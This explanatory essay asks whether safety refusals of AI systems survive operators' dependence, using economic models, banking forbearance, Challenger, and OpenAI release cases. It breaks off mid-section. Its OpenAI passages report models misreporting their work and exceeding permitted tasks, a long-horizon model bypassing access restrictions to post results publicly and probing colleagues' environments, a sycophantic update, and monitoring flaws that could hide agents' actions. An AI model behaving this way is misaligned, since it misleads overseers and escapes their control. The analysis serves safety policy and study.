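# Can a safety refusal of an AI system hold when its operators cannot do without it?

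## What is a safety refusal, and when can an operator not do without an AI system?

A safety refusal is a decision that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is too unsafe to deploy as proposed. Deploying a system means putting it to work on real tasks, for the public or inside a single organisation. The decision is made before deployment by the company that built the system, the organisation that wants to run it, or a public authority with power over either.

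OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a decision about one of its own models in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. The decision is well established, since OpenAI confirmed it again in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but the test results are known mainly from the company's own description.

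A safety refusal does relatively little harm when the people who want the system can carry on without it. But a hospital or an army may have nothing else that can do the work, and then the refusal itself causes harm, which somebody has to weigh against the harm it prevents.

### Where a refusal can arise

The earliest point is the developer's decision to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for this decision. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before release, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical,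 this requirement starts during development.

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. It has no option to refuse deployment outright, although finding the safeguards insufficient amounts to refusing the deployment as proposed. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the committee, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees both and may reverse a decision.

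That text may soon change. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's November account describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to outside customers. OpenAI adds that the advisory group "may", rather than must, review the resulting determinations.

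A buyer can refuse as well. In the American federal government, an information system needs a valid authorisation to operate before anyone switches it on, and NIST (2016), the US standards institute, applies the same rule to systems already running. An *authorizing official* signs the authorisation and, according to NIST's glossary, formally takes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* allows this official four decisions: to approve operating a system, to approve providing security controls that other systems share, to approve using a system based on another organisation's review, or to deny authorisation.

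NIST wrote these rules for security and privacy risks in general, so a system could meet them and still be a poor judge of who needs urgent medical care, for example. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office adds requirements for AI. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, explains that the memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and stop or pause its use if it fails to meet the minimum requirements.

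The last point at which a system can be refused before release is a regulator's approval. Makers of medicines and airliners may not sell a product until an authority has approved it. AI software needs such approval mainly where it falls under an older regime, such as the one for medical devices. General-purpose models face lighter rules. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These rules oblige or invite developers to set out their safety practices and follow them, but they do not require an official's permission before release. For the most capable models, then, a refusal in advance will usually have to come from the developer or the buyer.

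### Vetoes, warnings, restrictions and withdrawals

In a hypothetical case, an ambulance service wants an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, but a safety reviewer finds that it ranks some stroke calls too low.

A veto is a safety refusal that binds the people who want to deploy. If the reviewer writes a memo advising against the launch, and the head of the service is free to go ahead anyway, the memo is a warning. The reviewer has a veto if the service's rules forbid a launch without the reviewer's signature, and uses it by declining to sign. Even if the two documents have the same wording, the head of the service can lawfully proceed after the warning but not after the veto.

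Other terms apply once the system is running. A restriction is a limit placed for safety reasons on a system that stays in use, as when the service confines it to non-emergency calls after a bad week. Switching the system off is a withdrawal. An override occurs when someone with the power to do so deploys a system despite a refusal or a warning, or reverses a restriction. The head of the service overrides the reviewer by launching despite the memo, and would do so again by lifting the limit while the fault remained. An override that the rules provide for in advance is a waiver.

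Later cases carry these labels even where the news coverage used other words. "Ban" in a headline can mean almost any of them.

By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group issues warnings. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a safety refusal, and it bound the staff who had been preparing the launch. It is less clear whether it was a veto, because under the 2025 framework the chief executive could reverse such a decision, subject to the board. The decision therefore binds the company's leaders only as long as they keep to it.

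Training pauses and partial deployments are borderline cases of refusal. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks, which Free Press Journal reported together with the rewriting of the framework. A pause in training is a safety measure, but it neither refuses nor ends a deployment. Deployment comes in stages, so a company can decline to sell a model but let its own employees use it every day. A statement that a developer "refused" a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which use and which users the refusal covers.

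### Measuring dependence

Operational dependence is how much an operator loses, and for how long, if it must work without a given system. Three quantities describe it.

The first is the time it would take to put a replacement to work, including buying it, testing it and training staff. The second is the performance lost until then, while the operator relies on its fallback, which may be an older version, another system or a manual procedure. An operator can measure this loss fairly directly by running the fallback on ordinary work for a week and counting what it misses. The third is the number of acceptable substitutes. A rival product with the same fault is not acceptable, because it would fail the same review. Two products built on the same underlying model count as one substitute if the fault lies in the model.

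The time an operator needs to replace an AI system and the performance it loses in the meantime are better reported separately than multiplied into one figure, with a note on whether the operator can make up lost work later. Suppose a tax office needs 180 days to replace its fraud-detection system, and its staff catch 70% of what the system would catch. The shortfall is 0.3 × 180, or 54 days' worth of work. An ambulance service needs only ten days to replace its dispatch system, but by hand it can handle just 10% of the calls, so its shortfall is 0.9 × 10, or 9 days' worth. Multiplying makes the tax office look six times as dependent, which is wrong for most purposes because it can return to the missed cases next year, while the ambulance service can't make up for an unanswered call about a heart attack.

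Published claims of dependence rarely include such figures. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in the American security agencies. Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the United States did not design the technology, cannot replicate it and "cannot easily walk away from" it. This is an informed judgement, but he does not estimate how long replacement would take or how much performance would be lost. He also writes that the government's hedge is to bring in several competing suppliers quickly so that none becomes a choke point.

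The hedge increases the number of substitutes for any one company's model, which makes a refusal by that model easier to tolerate. It would help much less if every supplier's model had the same fault. Needing AI is different from needing a particular company's AI, as the Pentagon showed when it turned to other vendors during its dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

### How an unused system becomes indispensable

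An operator can depend on an AI system even before it has been used. The operator has managed without it so far, but the arrangements that made this possible may no longer exist or may no longer be good enough. The examples that follow are invented.

The new system may replace a version that the vendor is about to shut down. A hospital group uses an AI tool to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The vendor will shut down the old version on 31 March, and the new version fails the hospital's tests on 10 March. If the hospital refuses it, the pharmacists have three weeks to find something else. Customers who use a model over the internet are particularly exposed because they have no copy of the old version and the vendor sets the shutdown date.

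An operator can also come to depend on an AI system by dismantling the procedure it was meant to replace. For example, a city buys a system to sort reports of gas leaks and closes its telephone desk in June because it expects the system to start in July. The desk's forty clerks find other jobs. In August the system fails its safety review. The city handled these reports without AI for decades, but it no longer can, and it would need months to hire and train new clerks. The city alone created this dependence, but it still affects residents who smell gas.

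An emergency can create a need for an AI system. Suppose a new lung disease fills a region's hospitals, and a research group has a model, not yet approved, that predicts which patients will soon need a ventilator. Doctors did not need the model a month earlier, but now there are more patients than specialists can assess, and developing an alternative would probably take longer than the outbreak will last.

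Last, an operator may be unable to do without an AI system because its rivals have a comparable one. Suppose a bank's security team wants an AI tool that finds flaws in software, but the tool has failed review because it sometimes probes computers outside the bank. Criminals already have a similar tool and are using it against the bank. The team works as well as it did a year ago, but the bank is less safe because the criminals have improved. The bank therefore has to measure its lost performance against theirs, which means estimating what they have. This makes its claim that it needs the tool harder to check than in the other cases.

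A developer can invoke rivals too. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause resembles the bank's argument, but OpenAI would have to show only that withholding its model now prevents less harm than before, not that anyone needs the model. Because OpenAI would lower the standard before deciding on a release, it could give ordinary approval to a model it would otherwise have refused, and there would be no override to record.

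### Real dependence, claimed dependence and commercial hurry

An operator depends on an AI system when going without it would cause a large loss that the operator could not soon repair. If someone asserts this without offering a measurement, the dependence is only claimed. The claim may still be true, since a commander under fire has no time to test the fallback for a week, and secrecy may keep outsiders from seeing the evidence. But the people who know most about the fallback are often the ones asking for the system, so they have a reason to describe the fallback as hopeless. Some checks are easy. An operator that coped during the last outage has some kind of fallback, and one that never asked other suppliers for bids does not know how many substitutes it has.

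A developer that delays a release may lose sales, investors' confidence or its lead over competitors. These losses are a form of deployment pressure, the wider term for any harm that delay does to those who decide, but they are not operational dependence, because customers can keep working with what they already have. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. Rai noted that the decision to shelve it came just before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to have one product fewer, but customers could keep using its predecessor. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes refuse to release a model at a commercial cost, but we can infer little from it about what the same developer would do if hospitals were waiting for the model and had no alternative.

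ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California was suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety and accountability. This allegation, made in a lawsuit, is about haste, not about whether anyone depended on the models.

Hurry can also turn into dependence. A vendor eager to sell its new version may retire the old one early to save the cost of running both. The vendor's motive is still commercial, but once the old version shuts down, its customers have a real operational problem.

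## Why does the lack of an alternative weaken a safety refusal?

Suppose a safety reviewer refuses an AI system when its expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is larger than what the operator would lose by doing without the system, and otherwise approves it. That loss depends on what alternatives the operator has, so the reviewer can refuse a system to one operator and approve the identical system for another.

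The ambulance service's AI system ranks some stroke calls too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system has a 2% chance each year of causing a harm of 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 20 units a year. Doing without it would mean a loss of 5 units a year if the service keeps a manual dispatch desk as a fallback, and 60 if it has no desk. The reviewer refuses the system where there is a desk, because 20 is more than 5, and approves it where there is none, because 20 is less than 60, even though the system misranks the same calls in both cases. The reviewer tolerates a probability of harm of up to 0.5% a year with the desk and up to 6% without it, so closing the desk makes the standard twelve times looser.

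Nobody has to pressure or deceive the reviewer to get this result. Each decision is the cheaper one for society at the moment the reviewer makes it. (Whether it is right to set lives against costs in this way is a separate, moral question.)

### Why the operator keeps no fallback

The operator decides whether to keep the desk before the reviewer makes any decision. The operator pays the desk's full cost of 8 a year and would bear the full cost of working without the AI system. But it bears only a tenth of any harm the system does, while callers and their families bear the rest.

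| | Operator keeps a fallback | Operator keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides case by case | Refusal. Operator pays 13, total cost 13 | Approval. Operator pays 2, total cost 20 |
| Reviewer has a binding veto and must use it | Refusal. Operator pays 13, total cost 13 | Refusal. Operator pays 60, total cost 60 |

An operator that faces the case-by-case reviewer loses 13 if it keeps the desk (8 for the desk and 5 for working without the system) and 2 if it closes the desk (a tenth of 20). It therefore closes the desk and gets its approval. The operator loses 11 less this way, but callers face an expected harm of 18, and the total loss rises from 13 to 20.

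Under a binding veto, the reviewer must refuse the unsafe system whether or not there is a desk. The operator now faces a cost of 13 with the desk or 60 without it, so it keeps the desk, and the total cost is 13. Because the operator prepares for the refusal, it always avoids the outcome that makes the veto look harsh, an ambulance service with neither the AI system nor a desk.

However, some operators cannot prepare. For example, a hospital may have no fallback in the first weeks of an epidemic. Let *q* be the share of cases in which no fallback is possible. The binding veto leads to a loss of 60 in these cases and 13 in the others, so its average loss is 13(1 − *q*) + 60*q*. Case-by-case review leads to a loss of 20 in every case. The veto is therefore better only when *q* is below 7/47, or about 15%.

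A reviewer who could tell whether a fallback had been possible would do better than either rule by refusing only when it had. At a *q* of 15%, the average loss would be about 14. But every operator without a fallback gains by claiming that none was possible, so the reviewer would need a way to check.

### What the result depends on

The operator in this example knows how the reviewer will decide, but it does not need to plot against the reviewer to produce this outcome. The same thing happens if a finance director closes the desk to save 8 a year and faces no penalty for it.

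A binding veto helps only when the expected harm is between 13 and 60. Below 13, it wastes money because a fallback costs more than the harm it prevents. Above 60, operators keep a fallback even without the veto, because a case-by-case reviewer would refuse even an operator that had none. For a harm of 1,000, the range corresponds to a yearly probability of 1.3% to 6%. The reviewer also has to estimate that probability reasonably well. If the reviewer placed it in this range when the true figure was 0.2%, the veto would make operators spend 13 to avoid an expected harm of 2.

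Liability could replace the veto. An operator that bore more than 65% of the harm would keep the desk voluntarily, because its share of the total harm of 20 would exceed 13.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the operator bears the whole cost of doing without the system. When a city closes its telephone desk for gas leaks, residents bear most of that cost. An operator that must pay for the fallback itself, but bears less than about a seventh of the cost of working without the system, keeps no fallback even under a binding veto. The reviewer then refuses, and the total cost is 60, three times the cost of approval. A veto therefore gives the operator a reason to keep a fallback only through the operator's own costs, and it can fail badly when a refusal costs the operator little.

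The break-even share rises to 57% if the expected harm is 40, and falls to about 4% if working with neither the system nor a fallback causes a loss of 200. The more indispensable a system really is, the fewer exceptional cases it takes to make a rigid veto the worse rule.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, but once people have built them, it is better to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed that the government would never build this protection, they would live elsewhere. Because they expect the government to protect them, they move in, and the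 army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

The general argument has two periods. In the second, the government chooses the policy that is best for society, taking as given what people did in the first. But people took the policy they expected into account when they chose their first-period actions. By treating those actions as fixed, the government omits from its calculation the effect of the later policy on the earlier actions, multiplied by the effect of those actions on society's welfare. The omission is harmless only if one of these effects is zero. In the ambulance example, the later policy is the reviewer's decision and the earlier action is closing the desk, and neither effect is zero.

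Kydland and Prescott call the policy that is best at each moment "consistent", which can be confusing because that policy leads to worse results. They argue that even a policymaker who takes the whole future into account can get the worse result, because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their expected decisions influence people today. Likewise, better forecasts or more concern for the long term would not make a conscientious safety reviewer who decides case by case refuse an operator that has no fallback.

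Societies sometimes keep their commitments. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, yet as Kydland and Prescott point out, few people would seriously propose refusing patents for that reason. Commitments can also be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, or set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A rule that approves an unsafe system only if the operator proved beforehand that no fallback was possible would be flexible in this sense.

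The flood plain differs from AI in two ways. First, one house would not justify a levee, so each homeowner relies on others to build as well. The problem is worse for AI because a single hospital can be important enough to sway a reviewer. Second, Kydland and Prescott show that discretion fails even when policymakers know the timing and size of the effects of their actions, but reviewers of a new AI system know much less. Reviewers who expect to learn more next year have a good reason not to fix every decision now.

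*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies regulation under this kind of ignorance. In its model, a firm scales up a technology that it cannot scale back, and learns about the dangers both by deploying more and by waiting. The regulator knows no more than the firm and often less. A cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives, gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow at every later point, so it may need no special commitment. Other rules can fail because the regulator loses the incentive to follow through on them as the technology spreads. But the firm in the model chooses only how far and how fast to scale and makes no separate decision about a fallback, so the model does not cover what happens if operators dismantle their manual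 procedures while the cap is still low.

### Operators that do not prepare

The closest published match to the ambulance service comes from environmental economics. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer consider rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of complying. A firm may decline to invest, which forces the regulator to drop the rule. They show that an emissions tax alone may not remove the incentive to hold out, but tradable permits do. Their account of the problem applies to AI better than their solution does, because no comparable permit exists for AI systems that fail a safety review.

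People in other fields have made the argument from dependence, though these disputes do not show that anyone created the dependence on purpose. In 1987 fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest sued to overturn the suspension of the pesticide dinoseb as it applied to their crops. According to a Department of Justice brief, they claimed to depend on it economically because there was no practicable alternative. The growers used the pesticide but did not hold its registrations, and may never have expected to lose it.

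In the spring of 1972, Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors asked the American environmental regulator to suspend emission standards for 1975 cars. The regulator refused all five, and they challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit case *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the regulator had to explain, with reasons, how reliable its method was, particularly where a wrong refusal would do more damage than a wrong suspension. This test is sensible when the evidence is uncertain, but it also means that an industry the country cannot do without can demand more proof from the official who refuses it.

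Some companies might welcome a binding rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that makes a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular field. Certain minimum safety levels leave both better off than no regulation, because the rule serves as a commitment, but weak minimums can reduce safety below its unregulated level. The ambulance service has no such reason to welcome a veto, which would raise its bill from 2 to 13. An operator in its position would probably lobby against one.

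### Banks that fail together

Bank regulators practise *forbearance* when they leave a failing bank open although prudent regulation calls for closing it. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, explain why regulators might do this when many banks fail at once. In their basic model, two banks each lend to one of two industries. If only one bank fails, the survivor buys it. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them, and the regulator can either sell them to outside investors, who run banks less well, or rescue them with public money. A rescue is better whenever it costs less than the damage from a sale to outsiders. The banks foresee this and lend to the same industry, so that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator would like to rule out rescues in advance, but the banks would not believe such a promise.

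The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that banks are better than outsiders at running banks, since otherwise the regulator could sell failed banks to outsiders without loss. The second is that bank owners must keep a large stake, because owners with little to gain choose bad projects. If a small stake were enough, the regulator could take most of the shares when it rescued a bank, and owners would have little reason to seek a rescue.

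The equivalent for AI would be to approve the unsafe system but charge the operator for having no fallback. In the ambulance example, any charge above 11 a year would make it cheaper to keep the desk. But the charge could itself do damage if a public hospital had to pay it from its care budget, much as taking the owners' shares does in the bank model.

The evidence is fairly good that regulators behave as the model predicts. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a survey of 104 bank failures in 24 countries, in which authorities rescued 73 banks and liquidated 31. That shows how common rescues are, but not that they depend on the state of other banks. Brown and Dinç (2011) tested this directly in *Too Many to Fail?*. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000, and allowed for some weak banks being acquired before a government acts. Governments took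 over or closed 40 of 164 private banks. The rate of takeovers and closures rose by about 15 to 40% as the health of a country's other banks went from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so a failing bank was more likely to stay open when the other banks were weak too. The result held after controlling for financial crises and bank size.

It is much less clear that banks take similar risks in order to be rescued. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that there is no direct evidence linking similar risk-taking to the hope of rescue, and that bank managers may imitate one another to protect their reputations. Regulators also have other motives for delay. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) mention a wish to hide weak supervision or past mistakes, fear of setting off a panic, and elected officials' fear of losing office. Similarly, a reviewer who spares an indispensable AI system may be protecting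 the people who need it or defending an earlier decision to let them become dependent on it.

Forbearance toward weak banks can harm the economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. States with more forbearance had more lending and real estate activity at first, then larger declines in real estate, credit and output growth after forbearance ended in 1989. The estimates suggest that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–1991. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that closing weak banks too readily could cause a collapse that forbearance would have prevented. But it still recommends less discretion for supervisors in developing countries, partly because they have worse information and greater conflicts of interest. Both conditions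 are common in AI, where developers often know more about a system than anyone who reviews it.

### Where AI differs from banking

AI operators may all depend on the same system simply because each chose the best model on the market, so many hospitals using one model is not evidence that they expect leniency. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that when a few firms supply the models, individually reasonable choices add up to a collective vulnerability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as make predictions. If a fleet of agents shares one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other products rest, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents does not lower. A reviewer who found a serious fault in such a model would face the bank regulator's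 problem, since refusing it to everyone at once would leave few operators able to take over the work.

AI operators may also be better prepared than the ambulance example suggests. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold 80% of the market for foundation models according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), but most application developers keep a backup with another provider that they can switch to immediately. They probably do so because backups are cheap and protect revenue during ordinary outages. Similarly, the ambulance operator would keep its manual desk if the desk saved it more than 11 a year in other ways. But a second provider helps with a refusal only if its model passes the same review. A manual desk would still work if every available model misranked stroke calls, but it costs far more than a backup provider, and ordinary outages may not justify the expense.

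Leniency is probably more tempting for a reviewer of AI systems than for a bank regulator. A regulator who rescues a bank has to find the money immediately. A reviewer who approves an unsafe AI system spends nothing at the time, and the harm may fall on strangers years later or never occur.

Such leniency could have less effect on operators who expect a regulatory crackdown after a serious AI accident, because they have a reason to keep a fallback even if today's reviewer is lenient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether leading AI companies are too big to fail and discusses *charity hazard*, the weakening of a company's incentives when it expects government help after a disaster. The more one expects a crackdown, the less one should worry about charity hazard, because a bailout and a crackdown are unlikely to occur together.

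### Sunk costs and schedules

So far the reviewer has counted only losses that a refusal would cause, but people also count money they have already spent. Suppose the ambulance service has a desk and has paid 50 for the AI system. It would still lose only 5 from a refusal, because the 50 is gone whatever the reviewer decides. A manager who thinks a refusal would "waste" the purchase adds the 50, arrives at 55, and concludes that an expected harm of 20 is worth accepting. This mistake, the sunk-cost fallacy, has the same effect on the decision as real dependence. The reviewer can tell the two apart by asking what the operator would lose from today onwards, which includes any cancellation fee but not the original price.

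Defending an old investment can also be a sound commercial move. Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026) discusses electricity companies after natural gas became cheap. In a free market, they would have had to abandon coal plants that were no longer profitable, but a regulated company could instead tell its regulator that the plants were still viable. An AI vendor or a department that has staked its budget on a system has a similar reason to tell a reviewer that the system is still needed.

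A promised launch date adds pressure to deploy, since an agency that misses it may lose funding and a manager may lose credibility. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes this pressure at NASA, which needed to meet its launch schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. NASA always stopped flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not extend its schedule or budget to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the space shuttle seemed to tolerate. AI reviews often produce ambiguous findings, such as a fault that appears in a few tests out of a hundred, and people facing a deadline are most likely to neglect these.

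### Getting used to a known fault

Dependence weakens a refusal because operators lose more by going without the system. A reviewer can also gradually come to underestimate the system's danger. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to treat a known departure from its safety standards as normal because disaster has not followed. She developed the idea from the decision to launch the shuttle Challenger.

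Vaughan traces the process through the evidence engineers saw at the time. Some of it was mixed. For example, when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, the engineers were convinced that they had fixed the problem. Other incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Damage that occurred often enough began to look normal. NASA's formal reviews did not correct the error, because senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information and passed the groups' conclusions upwards. The internal safety organisation relied on NASA for its funding and authority and could not run independent tests. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, although nobody concealed the problem itself.

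An uneventful record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A system with a 2% yearly chance of disaster gets through ten years without one about 82% of the time, and a system ten times safer does so about 98% of the time. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.2 times as likely with the safer system. If the ambulance reviewer still lets the estimate drift from 2% to 0.4%, the expected harm falls to 4, which is less than the harm from using the fallback, and the reviewer approves the system even though the desk is open and staffed.

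Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to the same process. They cite commercial competition, releases without incident that are taken as proof of safety, safety teams whose findings may not reach decision-makers, and companies that set and enforce their own standards. In their view, people who urge caution now have to show that a system is unsafe, when others should have to show that it is safe. This makes a refusal harder to sustain even if nobody strictly needs the system.

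The evidence from Barkett and colleagues is suggestive at most. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since departing safety researchers and revised safety policies could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety information, and if they are normalising deviance, the revisions should follow moves by competitors. Nobody has yet run this test systematically. AI faults are also harder to inspect than a worn seal, so it is harder to tell whether a company has departed from a standard.

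The ambulance service that closes its desk to save money resembles what Barkett and colleagues call an amoral calculator, someone who knowingly weighs what they would gain by breaking a safety norm against what they would lose. The engineers Vaughan studied, however, sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. A binding veto changes what a calculating operator stands to lose, but it does nothing if the person who holds it has stopped seeing the fault as a reason to refuse.

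Familiarity can also create the dependence that makes a later refusal harder. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a warning that companies are coming to trust the unreliable output of language models and are skipping human oversight because "it worked last time". Employees who no longer check a system's work may lose the skill to do that work themselves. By the time a reviewer finds a serious fault, the manual procedure may exist only on paper, and the loss from doing without the system will have risen from about 5 to about 60, though no one decided to close the desk.

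## Do AI developers keep to their own safety refusals when a release is due?

A developer that reviews its own model stands to profit from the release, sets the safety standard and decides whether the model has met it. The developer can also change the model and review it again, which the buyer of a finished product usually can't do.

All the cases below come from OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025 the company launched on schedule despite complaints or doubts among its staff. In 2026 it paused the use of one model, delayed another and cancelled the release of a third. These cases mainly test whether refusals hold under commercial pressure, because none of the decisions left a hospital or an army without a system it needed.

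### Two GPT-4o launches and a withdrawal

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024 was the first big test of the company's new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

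The employees objected to the schedule, but they expected the model to pass. Nobody refused the release, so there was no refusal to override. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, said that one week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the company should not work this way again. It is well established that testing took a single week, because the critics and the company agree on it, but they disagree about whether that was long enough.

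Hurried testing can prevent a refusal by missing the fault that would have prompted it. If each week of testing had a 20% chance of exposing a particular fault (an invented figure), four weeks would expose it about 59% of the time. A company that tests for one week could therefore respect every refusal its testers issue and still release more faulty models than a company that tests for four.

In April, the testing team's representative and OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback would have let the testers reject the final version without delaying the launch. It would not have helped if both versions had the same fault.

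In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for it. The update generally did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company launched it.

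The testers' doubts were at most a warning. At the time, the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception more to track progress. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account and says it went ahead with the launch because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then tested it partly by checking whether users liked it, so a model that had learned to please would do well on both. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and user trials ahead of the testers' impressions.

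The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that testers had doubts and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. It does not show how many testers had doubts, or whether any advised against the launch.

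In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o on safety grounds, so restoring it did not override a safety refusal. But the reversal is evidence that customers' dependence can bring a model back even when a newer one is available, because customers decide whether the newer one is an adequate substitute. They would probably also protest if OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons, although OpenAI would then have a stronger reason not to restore it.

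### A pause on internal use

The first case from 2026 concerns a model that only OpenAI's staff could use. The company had trained it to work on hard problems for long periods without supervision, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that the model often kept looking for a way around technical barriers where earlier models had given up. In one test it got past restrictions on outside access and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company.

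OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company temporarily withdrew the model, which staff were already using. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, since a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

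OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other computing environments without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

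The pause seems to have constrained people who wanted to use the model, but no customers were waiting for the model. OpenAI does not say who called for the pause or whether anyone resisted it. The only evidence that access was safe to restore comes from OpenAI, which notes that the model does not always repeat the bad action when a situation is replayed.

Outside reviewers later found some reason to doubt OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified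 this. The weaknesses may not have affected the monitor OpenAI built for the long-horizon model.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

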